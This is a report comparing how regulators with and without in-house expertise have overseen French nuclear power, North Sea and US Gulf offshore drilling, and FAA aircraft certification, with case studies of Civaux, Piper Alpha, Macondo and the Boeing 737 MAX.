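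At the end of 2022 ASN had 516 full-time posts and IRSN had nearly 1,760, though only a quarter to a third of IRSN's work concerned reactor safety and major accidents.

### Rules without legal force

For the first Westinghouse-type reactors, EDF and the French authorities agreed to apply American regulations. They then wrote their own rules. Mangeon and Pallez (2018), in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, a study based on about 300 archive documents, count some 30 French "fundamental safety rules" by the mid-1980s, far fewer than the nearly 100 guides the American regulator had published by the end of the 1970s. The French rules described good practice and were not legally binding. The CEA and EDF drafted them, and the regulator, which still had little technical competence, approved them.

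EDF could also negotiate over numerical safety targets. In July 1977 the minister told EDF that the chance of a reactor causing "unacceptable consequences" should be no more than one in a million per year. EDF replied that this approach was "not well founded" and premature. Eight months later the minister agreed that the figures were only orders of magnitude, so what could have been a performance-based rule became guidance.

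Mangeon and Pallez attribute the loose rules partly to a "small world" of engineers who had attended the same schools and moved between the same organisations. The government also wanted to build quickly, and French experts blamed American rules for slow licensing. Opponents of nuclear power were going to court, and Mangeon and Pallez think officials probably avoided binding rules partly to prevent public hearings. In the United States, such hearings had helped produce the detailed rule on core cooling.

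By Kaplow's argument, detailed rules should suit a large series of similar reactors. But with a single operator, the regulator could settle a question once and apply the answer to the whole series, so a written rule would have saved less work. The drawback was EDF's influence. *Energy Risk Regulation in France* (Poumadère and Mays, 1997) quotes the rapporteur of a national energy debate, who said EDF had been "both the operator and the regulator".

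French regulation became more formal after 2006, when a new law let ASN issue binding decisions. ASN used this power more after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In explaining this change, Mangeon (who worked at IRSN) and Pallez emphasise pressure for openness rather than a sudden growth in expertise. They also found that much of the older system survived, including the expert groups and the habit of settling technical questions through discussion.

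### How the technical dialogue works

French engineers call this discussion the technical dialogue. It begins when the operator submits a safety report or proposes a change to a plant. ASN sends the file to IRSN with a list of questions. IRSN's specialists examine the operator's evidence, sometimes run their own calculations, and give ASN an opinion.

On the most sensitive subjects, ASN also consults one of seven standing expert groups. Their members come from universities, inspection bodies, nuclear operators, foreign regulators and civil society. The group reads the analysis by IRSN or ASN's own staff and makes recommendations. ASN then decides, and it can depart from the advice because it also has to consider the law and matters such as national security. In 2024 IRSN gave ASN 179 formal opinions and the groups held 22 full meetings, according to ASNR's *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté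 nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025).

Fugit and Piednoir were struck by the idea that demonstrating safety means "confronting doubts". They contrast this with an American system of audits against a fixed list, though they admit the description they heard was simplified. The sociologist Stéphanie Tillement and her team spent five years studying a nuclear plant. According to IMT, her university group, she also found that informal discussion of doubts strengthened relations between regulator and operator. Nuclear organisations are partners in her research.

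The dialogue can also lead to fewer requirements. In some ten-year reviews, experts proposed extra protection against earthquakes, which are rare in mainland France. EDF argued that some of these measures would complicate operators' work enough to make it less reliable. Mathias Roger, a researcher who studied how earthquake risk is treated, told Fugit and Piednoir that this argument was convincing.

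### The cracks at Civaux

French law sets no fixed lifetime for a reactor, but EDF must review each one every ten years. It has to check that the reactor meets all the rules that apply to it and look for improvements by comparing it with the requirements for newer plants. The second task is much more open-ended. EDF first prepares a common file for each class of reactor, and ASN eventually takes a position on whether each reactor can continue operating.

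In October 2021, during the ten-year inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, EDF's experts found cracks in the pipes that supply emergency cooling water. The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and a corrosive environment together crack a vulnerable metal. Nobody had expected it in this stainless steel, and the standard tests could hardly detect it. EDF shut down 12 reactors during 2022 to examine them and make preventive repairs.

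| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | At ASN's request, EDF presents possible causes, a short-term inspection plan and an improved ultrasonic test. ASN consults IRSN and an expert group |
| April 2022 | IRSN advises caution about the new test |
| July 2022 | IRSN uses its own calculation tools to confirm that a reactor would still meet the safety criterion if two of the cooling circuits broke completely. ASN approves EDF's strategy |
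| September 2022 | IRSN recommends closer control of oxygen in the pipes, because oxygen may help cracks to start and grow |
| October 2022 | The expert group urges caution about EDF's estimates of how fast cracks grow, and warns that repeated heating and cooling could extend them |
| December 2022 to March 2023 | EDF presents an inspection plan for 2023–2025 and revises it at ASN's request. ASN approves it |

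The ten-year review and the safety criterion for the July calculation came from written requirements. Through discussion, the parties settled the inspection programme, how far to trust the ultrasonic test and what to assume about crack growth. Nobody had expected this type of damage, so a detailed rule would probably not have covered it.

ASN could challenge EDF because IRSN had studied stress corrosion for several years and ASN had its own specialists in pressurised equipment. IRSN could also take its findings directly to the regulator, which the American laboratory researchers who doubted the core cooling criteria in 1971 could not do. But both ASN and IRSN relied on EDF to find and report the cracks.

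Foreign experts told EDF that they would have chosen a similar strategy. That is some evidence that the decisions were sound, although EDF chose the experts.

### The dispute over the merger

In early 2023 the government announced that it wanted to merge ASN and IRSN. Parliament left the plan out of a nuclear law that June but passed it as a separate law on 21 May 2024.

The argument for speed was based on the coming workload. EDF had applied to build two large reactors at Penly, start-ups wanted quick reviews of unfamiliar designs, and dozens of older reactors needed decisions about operating beyond 40 years. Fugit and Piednoir judged that the existing system had worked satisfactorily since 2006 but might be less suited to the nuclear revival. The energy minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, repeatedly quoted a 2014 report in which the national audit office described "permanent tension" between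 the two bodies.

This was weak evidence that the separation caused delay. The auditors had noted improvements in 2018 and 2021, and in the Civaux case IRSN gave its first opinion about two months after ASN asked for it. ASN was also already doing much technical analysis without IRSN. It was handling 74 percent of 40 ongoing safety reviews entirely in-house, in a field covering research sites, fuel factories and dismantling.

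On independence, there were arguments for and against the merger. ASN was legally independent of ministers, whereas IRSN answered to five ministries, so a merger would give IRSN's experts more protection from the government. Opponents were more concerned about protecting the experts from the regulator. The trade union CGT argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that whoever takes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. With two bodies, an outsider could compare IRSN's published opinion with ASN's decision and ask ASN to explain any difference. After a merger, outsiders can make that comparison only if the single organisation chooses, or is obliged, to publish both the opinion and the decision.

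### The merged authority since January 2025

The new Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR) opened on 1 January 2025. It brought together 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The IRSN service that supplies workers with radiation badges moved to the CEA. ASNR presented its rules of procedure to OPECST before adopting them.

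In March 2026, ASNR's director general, Olivier Gupta, reported on its first year in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* (Gupta, 2026). He wrote that the authority had kept its work going, set up a single crisis centre and decided how to publish expert opinions. Most of the support departments merged on the first day, but the main reorganisation of the technical departments was still to come in 2026. An ethics commission now advises on staff moving between ASNR and the companies it oversees. Gupta wants to encourage such moves because specialists are scarce, though they carry a risk of regulatory capture.

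ASNR continues to produce its own evidence. In November 2026 it opened facilities at Cadarache in southern France to test passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) reports that the aim is to assess new reactor designs independently. But ASNR still buys some expertise from outside. In October it sought an independent firm to review EDF's environmental impact study for two reactors at Gravelines, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026).

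It is too early to tell whether the merger has made reviews faster or experts less candid. ASNR (2026) describes itself as "fully operational". A team of foreign regulators will examine it in 2027.

### What regulators told the Swedish inspectorate

*Experience with Regulatory Strategies in Nuclear Power Oversight* (Melber and Durbin, 2005), commissioned by the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, examines how regulators chose between rules, discussion and other approaches. Melber and Durbin interviewed experienced regulators from Canada, Finland, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States, but not France. They asked structured, open-ended questions about six strategies, then discussed the results with participants at a workshop. They looked for common experiences and did not rank countries or test whether any strategy reduced accidents.

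| Strategy | Main benefit | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: detailed rules | Requirements are clear | Takes responsibility away from the company, uses a lot of the regulator's resources and is hard to change |
| Case-based: a separate judgement each time | Adapts to unusual situations | Can seem arbitrary or unfair, and uses a lot of resources |
| Outcome-based: safety results | The company chooses its methods | Good measures of safety are hard to find |
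| Risk-based: estimates of risk | Helps to set priorities | Has problems with methods and data, and is unsuitable on its own |
| Process-based: the company's own procedures | Gives the regulator a deep understanding of the company | Procedures are hard to evaluate and must be linked to results |
| Self-assessment by the company | The company keeps responsibility for safety | Is unsuitable on its own and often lacks public trust |

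Regulators typically combined two or three strategies, and sometimes four, on a single issue. They had come to rely less on prescription but went back to it when they needed a company to act or wanted to close a case. *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024), a later study by the NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency, drew on nearly 50 interviews in 13 countries and also favoured moving between the two approaches. It recommends giving companies more freedom when both they and the regulator have a mature safety culture. The people interviewed for the NEA study worked for regulators or nuclear companies, so neither study shows how the public would judge these arrangements.

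The regulators in the Swedish study said that the choice of strategy affects the expertise they and the companies need. The difficulties they described suggest, for instance, that inspectors using a process-based strategy need to understand how an organisation works as well as its reactor. A regulator that combines three or four strategies needs several kinds of skill.

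## Offshore oil and gas: regulators who started behind the industry

Private companies worked out how to drill for oil at sea, and the governments that licensed them had little experience of their own. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, writes that a government new to the industry starts well behind it and cannot realistically catch up. According to the hypothesis, such governments should rely on general principles or company-written plans. Britain and Norway eventually did, but Britain wrote detailed rules first, and the United States kept its detailed rules for decades, taking many of them from the industry.

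### Britain's first offshore rules

In the early 1960s the British part of the North Sea seemed likely to contain gas, and the government wanted to profit from it quickly. The Continental Shelf Act 1964 simply extended the 1930s onshore licensing system out to sea. Each licence obliged the company to obey the minister's written safety instructions, and the minister told companies to follow a code of practice from the Institute of Petroleum. The code had no legal force, and the only penalty for ignoring it seems to have been loss of the licence. In December 1965 BP's drilling rig Sea Gem sank and 13 men died.

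The inquiry into the sinking recommended a statutory code with credible penalties, as in the United States. It also warned that generalisations about such a large and complex industry could be "both inapt and dangerous". In 1971 Parliament passed an Act that let ministers make detailed safety regulations, and expected ministers to update them quickly as technology changed. Ministers took until 1980 to issue all 11 sets. The Piper field began producing oil in 1976, two years before the regulations on fire-fighting equipment and four years before those on controlling wells.

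Britain therefore wrote detailed rules for an industry it was still struggling to understand, which counts against the hypothesis. The rules reflected a legal need more than technical knowledge, because inspectors could hardly enforce a voluntary code.

By 1977 the Robens committee had persuaded the government to replace detailed safety law onshore with general duties. That year ministers applied those duties offshore as well, but kept the detailed regulations. The Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division enforced both, although the department also issued drilling licences. In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne recommended leaving the division in charge. Two members dissented because they saw a "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between the regulator and the industry.

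### Piper Alpha

A permit to work is a form that records which equipment is out of service and who is working on it. On 6 July 1988, the day shift on the Piper Alpha platform had removed a safety valve from a pump and had not yet put it back. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded.

The explosion disabled the platform's fire-control systems. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the shared pipelines, which fed the fire. Nobody told the men in the accommodation block to escape however they could. In all, 167 men died.

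The permit system had already failed in 1987, when a worker died on the platform. The Department of Energy investigated, and the operating company, Occidental, was fined. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the company still often ignored its own permit procedures. He called the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". Inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, but they had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety.

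The regulators were also short of staff, though politicians disputed by how much. In the Commons debate on Cullen's report, printed in Hansard (1990), Labour's Frank Dobson said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section had been vacant. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that there were now 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980. The two men were probably counting different groups at different dates. Wakeham conceded that the department had trouble competing for people with the right skills, and said it had raised their pay by 23 percent.

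### Why Cullen chose safety cases

Cullen thought detailed rules had contributed to the problem by encouraging companies to comply with each regulation instead of looking for hazards on their own platforms. Such rules also dealt poorly with accidents in which several components interact, as they had on Piper Alpha. A regulator also could not manage day-to-day safety on a platform it did not operate.

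Lord Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case, as British nuclear sites already did. The operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system worked and that workers would have a temporary refuge and a way off the platform. The regulator had to accept the safety case before the platform could operate. A company that then failed to follow its own procedures could face prosecution.

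Cullen was less certain about who should regulate. He recommended "on balance" that responsibility move to the Health and Safety Executive. According to Wakeham, Cullen had found no evidence that the energy department put production before safety. Wakeham accepted the move on the grounds that the industry had become more complex and that the safety authorities had developed since 1980.

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The Safety Case Regulations took effect in 1993, and between 1995 and 1998 new regulations, most of which set goals, replaced the old detailed ones.

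The industry welcomed the Cullen report's recommendations. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that the operators' trade association had proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry. Charles Woolfson, an academic critic, later argued in Times Higher Education that companies used the language of goal-setting to resist any specific target as "old-fashioned" and to keep control of decisions.

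### Did the North Sea become safer?

Britain had two disasters on offshore installations, Sea Gem and Piper Alpha, in the 24 years before Cullen's inquiry. When Paterson wrote in 2011, there had been no others in the 18 years since the Safety Case Regulations took effect. This is weaker evidence for the regulations than it seems, because even if they made no difference and such disasters happened at random about once every 12 years, there would be roughly a 22 percent chance of going 18 years without one.

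The regulator's own early evaluation, the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), reported a "substantial reduction in risk". But this finding came from the risk calculations in a limited number of safety cases, which the companies had prepared, not from a count of accidents.

Other changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the safety cases. By the end of 1990, two years before the regulations existed, operators expected to have spent £750 million on safety since the disaster. The energy department had also required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines to stop one platform from feeding a fire on another. Aberdeen University researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten said the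 main influence was the Cullen report.

The managers mostly supported safety cases but had some complaints. Small companies struggled with the paperwork, and one drilling company had to write separate safety cases for identical rigs. Many companies lacked the expertise to calculate the risks and hired consultants, so the people running a platform did not always do the analysis that was meant to make them think about its hazards. The managers' most common worry was that the supporting regulations and codes would bring back detailed rules. By the end of 1995, complying with the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

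More serious doubts about safety cases arose later, when the Health and Safety Executive inspected about 100 platforms because it was concerned that they were deteriorating. It reported in 2007 that companies had trouble keeping track of which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance, and that the condition of pipes and valves was declining. Engineers had lost influence within oil companies, and senior managers did not fully understand the danger of operating with worn safety equipment. Operators were supposed to keep an up-to-date safety case for each of these platforms.

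Paterson does not think this discredits the approach, because the regulator found the problem. He thinks a safety-case regulator's main job is to look for what the company fails to see. But the problem did not go away entirely. Thirty years after Piper Alpha, the Health and Safety Executive warned that gas releases had brought some operators "perilously close to disaster", according to The Press and Journal.

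### Norway builds its own oil company

Norway also began by depending on foreign companies. The American company Phillips found Ekofisk, the country's first big oil field, in 1969. But the government set out to gain expertise by taking part in the industry. In 1972 parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate. Statoil received at least half of each new licence, which put its staff alongside experienced foreign engineers. Mobil, another American company, developed the huge Statfjord field and ran it until 1987, when Statoil took over.

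Much of the Norwegian state's expertise was in a company that the regulator had to oversee, as in British nuclear power. But the directorate could recruit from Norway's growing pool of engineers who had worked on offshore fields.

On 27 March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating rig that housed workers at Ekofisk, lost one of its five legs in a storm and capsized. Of the 212 people on board, 123 died. A crack had spread from a poor weld in one of the braces that held the leg. Several bodies shared responsibility for the rig's safety, including the maritime authorities and a private classification society, which checks ships and rigs against technical standards.

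In 1985 the government gave the directorate overall responsibility for safety offshore and made "internal control" the basis of regulation. Under this management-based approach, each company must have a system for checking that it complies with the law, and the regulator examines whether the system works. The directorate had started developing the idea before the Kielland disaster, which hastened the change. Over the next two decades Norway replaced most of its detailed requirements with goals. Official guidelines recommend technical standards, and a company that uses another method must show that the method is at least as good.

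In Norway, companies need the regulator's consent at important stages, such as starting production, but the regulator does not have to accept a safety case for each platform, as it does in Britain. Unions and employers help the regulator develop the regulations. In the book edited by Le Coze and Journé, Preben Lindøe presents this three-way cooperation as a key to how Norway governs offshore risks.

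In Norway, rules became less detailed as the state gained expertise, which is almost the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. That expertise has not guaranteed strict oversight either. In 2019 Norway's Auditor General criticised the safety regulator, by then separate from the directorate, for doing too little to check that companies had corrected the faults it found.

### American rules from the industry's own committees

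The United States never created a state oil company. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to private companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. It had a large body of detailed rules, many of them written by others.

American regulators often adopt an industry standard by naming it in a regulation, which makes it legally binding. In this industry, most standards come from committees of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association. *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* (Eilperin and Higham, 2010) describes a regulation on undersea well pressures that MMS completed two weeks after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The agency had not written this regulation or dozens of earlier ones. The article mentions two favourable comments on the proposal, one from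 an industry group and one from BP, which pointed out that it had helped to develop the standard.

This practice lets a regulator with little expertise have detailed rules. It costs the government very little, and the people who write the standards know the equipment. But the companies decide which subjects the standards cover and how demanding they are, and an agency that could not have written a standard may not notice what is missing from it. According to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, the national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster considered API's position compromised because API lobbied for more drilling while writing safety standards.

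The industry also resisted rules it had not chosen. In 1991 MMS proposed that companies run safety management systems, but companies and sceptical officials held up the plan for nearly 20 years (Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency*). Companies also defeated a proposal to make them report more accident data, so they had no legal duty to report near misses or every uncontrolled release of oil and gas. MMS therefore lacked information as well as expertise.

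### Inspectors with checklists

MMS inspectors worked from a national list of possible violations, most of which concerned tests of safety devices. According to a National Academies study, one large company in the Gulf of Mexico carried out 78,813 tests in a year. MMS staff watched 9.3 percent of them and relied on the company's records for the rest.

Meanwhile the industry moved into deeper water. Between 1985 and 2009 the number of producing wells in Gulf waters more than 1,000 feet deep rose from 65 to 602. The number of inspectors rose only from 55 in 1985 to 58 some 20 years later. In 2010 an Interior Department review board counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 55 facilities, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Off the West Coast there was one inspector for every five facilities.

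The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), based partly on interviews with more than 140 employees, found that inspectors started work with no standard training, tests or certification. The engineers who approved changes to wells were overloaded. In the New Orleans district, applications for such changes rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009. Engineers on call at night could not open the permit database from home. Some companies telephoned one district office after another until they found an engineer who would approve their request, which staff called "engineer shopping".

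Regulators struggled to hire good people because the oil industry paid better. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports from the national commission's staff investigation that senior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the effort to stop the Deepwater Horizon spill. Both said they would hire a major oil company.

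Politics also contributed to the shortage of expertise. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found in *Deep Water* (January 2011) that demand for lease revenue had pushed MMS to put production ahead of safety. Over 20 years, the agency's budget for leasing and regulation had stayed flat or shrunk while deepwater production boomed. Carrigan adds in *Reform in Real Time* that the public and politicians had gradually come to favour production.

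### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing BP's Macondo well, which began under 5,000 feet of water and extended 13,000 feet below the seabed. The crew had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. They checked the cement with a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. The readings showed something was wrong, but the crew and BP's managers on the rig decided the cement was sound. Oil and gas then rushed up the well and exploded. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

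In the passage reprinted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), the commission points out that MMS did not require a negative-pressure test or specify how to do one. MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement. American offshore regulation therefore covered the devices on its checklist in detail but had almost no requirements for some of the most important steps in a deepwater well. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing complained that MMS had put companies "on the honor system" by letting them decide how to comply with one of its safety requirements.

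### Would goal-setting have prevented the disaster?

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, many people favoured safety goals over detailed rules. A British parliamentary committee judged Britain's safety-case system superior to the American system. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) recommended moving from mainly detailed rules to safety goals. In an industry survey reported by Offshore Engineer, 76 percent of respondents considered goal-setting the most effective approach, though companies have an interest in choosing their own methods.

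The best evidence for this view is the commission's list of nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo, such as skipping a test of the cement and not investigating the strange pressure readings further. A less risky alternative was available each time, and at least seven of the decisions saved time. None of them would necessarily have caused a blowout on its own. A safety case is meant to deal with risks that build up in this way, because the company has to explain how it will control the risks of the whole operation, including its contractors' work. At Macondo, BP had designed the well, Halliburton had supplied the cement and Transocean owned the rig, but MMS directly regulated only BP.

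However, MMS would have had to judge the safety case, and it might not have judged it well. One of the nine decisions was BP's plan to set a cement plug in seawater 3,000 feet below the seabed, much deeper than usual, and MMS approved it. An agency that missed the danger in one specific step would probably not have found it in a document of several hundred pages. Several of the other decisions came in the last days or hours, long after any regulator would have accepted a safety case. A good safety case might have prepared the crew to make those decisions better, but only if they knew and used it.

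New Zealand's experience shows the risk of giving companies responsibility for safety without a capable regulator. An explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in November 2010. *What makes an effective relationship between a regulator and dutyholder?* (Berry, Vassie and McBride, 2024) recounts that a 1992 law had made employers primarily responsible for safety. The royal commission on the disaster thought this was right in principle. But the labour department had too few inspectors and had treated the law as a reason to do less itself.

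The law professor Rena Steinzor suggests that BP's experience with British safety cases contributed to the attitude to risk that it brought to the Gulf. Paterson rejects this. He argues that no regulator could write detailed rules for all of such a complicated industry, and that looking for a company's blind spots is much more straightforward. He is probably right about the first point but seems too optimistic about the second, because finding what an experienced drilling company has overlooked takes people who understand drilling, and MMS could not hire enough of them.

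Detailed rules would also have depended on expertise in government. A rule that only required a negative-pressure test would have changed nothing, because the crew carried one out. A useful rule would have specified which readings counted as a failure and what to do next, and someone in government would have needed to know enough to write it or to recognise a good version from the industry. Safety cases might well have reduced the risk at Macondo if the United States had also had a regulator like Britain's, but with MMS as it was in 2010, they would probably have added little except paperwork.

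### The mixture since 2010

The National Commission recommended both stronger detailed rules, at least as strict as those of other oil-producing countries, and, in addition, safety cases for the riskiest areas, such as water more than 5,000 feet deep. It also called for an independent safety agency, funded by industry fees, with pay scales like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At the time, inspection fees covered only about 3 percent of the regulator's budget.

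The government followed part of this advice. It broke up MMS and in 2011 moved safety to a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which is still inside the Interior Department. It did not adopt the British safety case. The commission had also called for an industry safety body like the one nuclear utilities founded after Three Mile Island, and insisted that it be separate from API. Companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but within API.

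In the autumn of 2010, the Interior Department issued the management-system rule that companies had resisted since 1991. The rule requires each operator to analyse its hazards, write procedures and plan for emergencies. Its core was a previously voluntary API standard. A 2013 revision gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work and required independent audits. The main difference from Britain is that the US regulator does not have to accept a company's plan before work begins. This demands less expertise from officials, but a weak plan may go unnoticed until an audit or an accident.

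The department also began requiring negative-pressure tests in 2010, and in 2016 it issued a much broader well control rule that combines several types of requirement. Much of the rule concerns the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well that should seal it in an emergency but had failed to at Macondo.

| Requirement in the 2016 rule | Type |
|---|---|
| A blowout preventer on the seabed must have two sets of blades that can cut the drill pipe | Detailed |
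| The blowout preventer must be able to seal the well under the highest pressure expected | Performance-based |
| The company must write and follow its own plan for monitoring difficult wells from shore | Management-based |
| Equipment must meet the API standard for blowout preventers | Detailed, adopted from industry |

Another provision concerns drilling mud, the heavy fluid that holds back oil and gas during drilling. If the mud is too light, oil and gas can enter the well, and if it is too heavy, it can crack the rock. The rule sets a standard safety margin of half a pound per gallon below the weight that would crack the rock, but a company can justify a different margin by presenting a technical argument to the regulator's engineers, much as it would in a safety case.

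The Interior Department relaxed parts of the rule in 2019 and tightened others in 2023, but kept its mix of requirement types. The 2019 version let companies send reports of failed blowout-preventer parts to an outside body instead of the regulator, but since the 2023 revision they have had to send them directly to the regulator.

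## Civil aviation: the manufacturer's engineers act for the regulator

American airliners must meet thousands of pages of safety rules, but employees of the manufacturer make most of the official findings that a new airliner meets them, acting on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). How detailed a rule is and who judges compliance with it are therefore separate questions. Aviation also counts against the hypothesis, because the government wrote detailed rules for aircraft even though private companies built them.

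### An industry that asked for regulation

In the early 1920s an American needed no federal licence to fly an aeroplane or to sell seats in one. According to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, airlines faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The FAA says industry leaders urged him to sign it because they believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action.

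Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, since manufacturers distrusted one another and the aviation lobby often failed to agree. Lee (2012), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, describes how Hoover got trade associations to devise solutions to the industry's problems, which the government then helped carry out.

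The government had some expertise of its own. The Post Office had flown the mail, the army and navy operated aircraft, and a federal advisory committee did aeronautical research. But the first regulator, William MacCracken, was a lawyer and former army pilot who came from the industry. He had helped to organise an air mail carrier and been its general counsel, according to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*.

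MacCracken's first regulations, issued on 31 December 1926, required licences for pilots, mechanics and aircraft, and set air traffic rules. Delegation began almost as early. The FAA's profile *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes how his medical director chose doctors across the country to examine pilots.

By 2011 the aviation regulations had 460 sections and filled more than 3,600 pages (Parks, 2011, *The first regulations*). Some standards for airliners are detailed rules. In a cabin with 20 or more seats, for example, the aisle must be at least 15 inches wide near the floor and 20 inches wide higher up. Others are performance-based. The manufacturer of a larger airliner must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits.

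Kaplow's argument helps to explain why the rules became so detailed. Manufacturers build thousands of copies of a design, and the same questions about aisles, exits and engines come up with every new model. The people who wrote aviation's rules could also learn from a long record of accident investigations, whereas nuclear regulators had few accidents to study.

### From individual designees to a company-wide authorisation

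The FAA issues a type certificate for each new design and a separate airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to that design. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA which standards apply and how it will show that the design meets them. Its engineers then do the tests and analyses. Someone must review this work and formally find that the design complies. For each finding, the FAA decides whether to make the finding itself or delegate it.

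For decades the FAA delegated findings to individuals called designated engineering representatives. Most worked for a manufacturer, though some were independent consultants. The FAA appointed each one, and each had a regular contact at the agency who oversaw their work.

The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Under this scheme the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company then appoints and manages its own representatives. At Boeing, representatives could no longer freely take questions to the FAA's specialists, because Boeing managers and advisers handled most communication. This was meant to spare the FAA's experts too many enquiries so that they could concentrate on new or risky features. The representatives were on the manufacturer's payroll, unlike the outside evaluators that some people want inside AI companies.

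The most detailed account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. Such a high share was not unusual, as four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

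The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 employees to oversee some 1,500 Boeing representatives. Only 24 of the employees were engineers, six of them senior. Each engineer therefore had more than 60 representatives to oversee, in addition to the findings the FAA had kept for itself.

### The software on the 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If the angle gets too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, the pilot's control column did not resist as smoothly as FAA standards require.

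Boeing dealt with this by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A detailed rule about handling was thus part of the reason Boeing installed the software.

At first MCAS could act only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the force of the manoeuvre were high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor, and could do so repeatedly if the reading stayed high.

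Boeing had the expertise to design a safer MCAS, because its engineers had already designed a more cautious version for a military tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

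### How the safety assessment treated pilots

A manufacturer has to work out what would happen if each system failed. The worse the outcome, the rarer the failure must be. The table gives the limits in FAA guidance and applies them to an imaginary fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, which makes 1.2 million hours a year in total.

| Severity of the failure | Maximum frequency | In the imaginary fleet |
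|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 12 a year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 1 in about 8 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 1 in about 830 years |

FAA guidance also says that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. A system that depends on one sensor can therefore be acceptable if its failure would be only "major", but not if it would be catastrophic.

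Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". This rating depended on the assumption, which FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would feel the heavy force on the controls and immediately correct it. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the less critical rating let the company avoid more complex safety assessments.

Boeing had evidence that this assumption could fail. In a simulator test in November 2012, before Boeing made MCAS stronger, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". In later documents, Boeing put a typical reaction time at about four seconds but repeated the warning about slow reactions.

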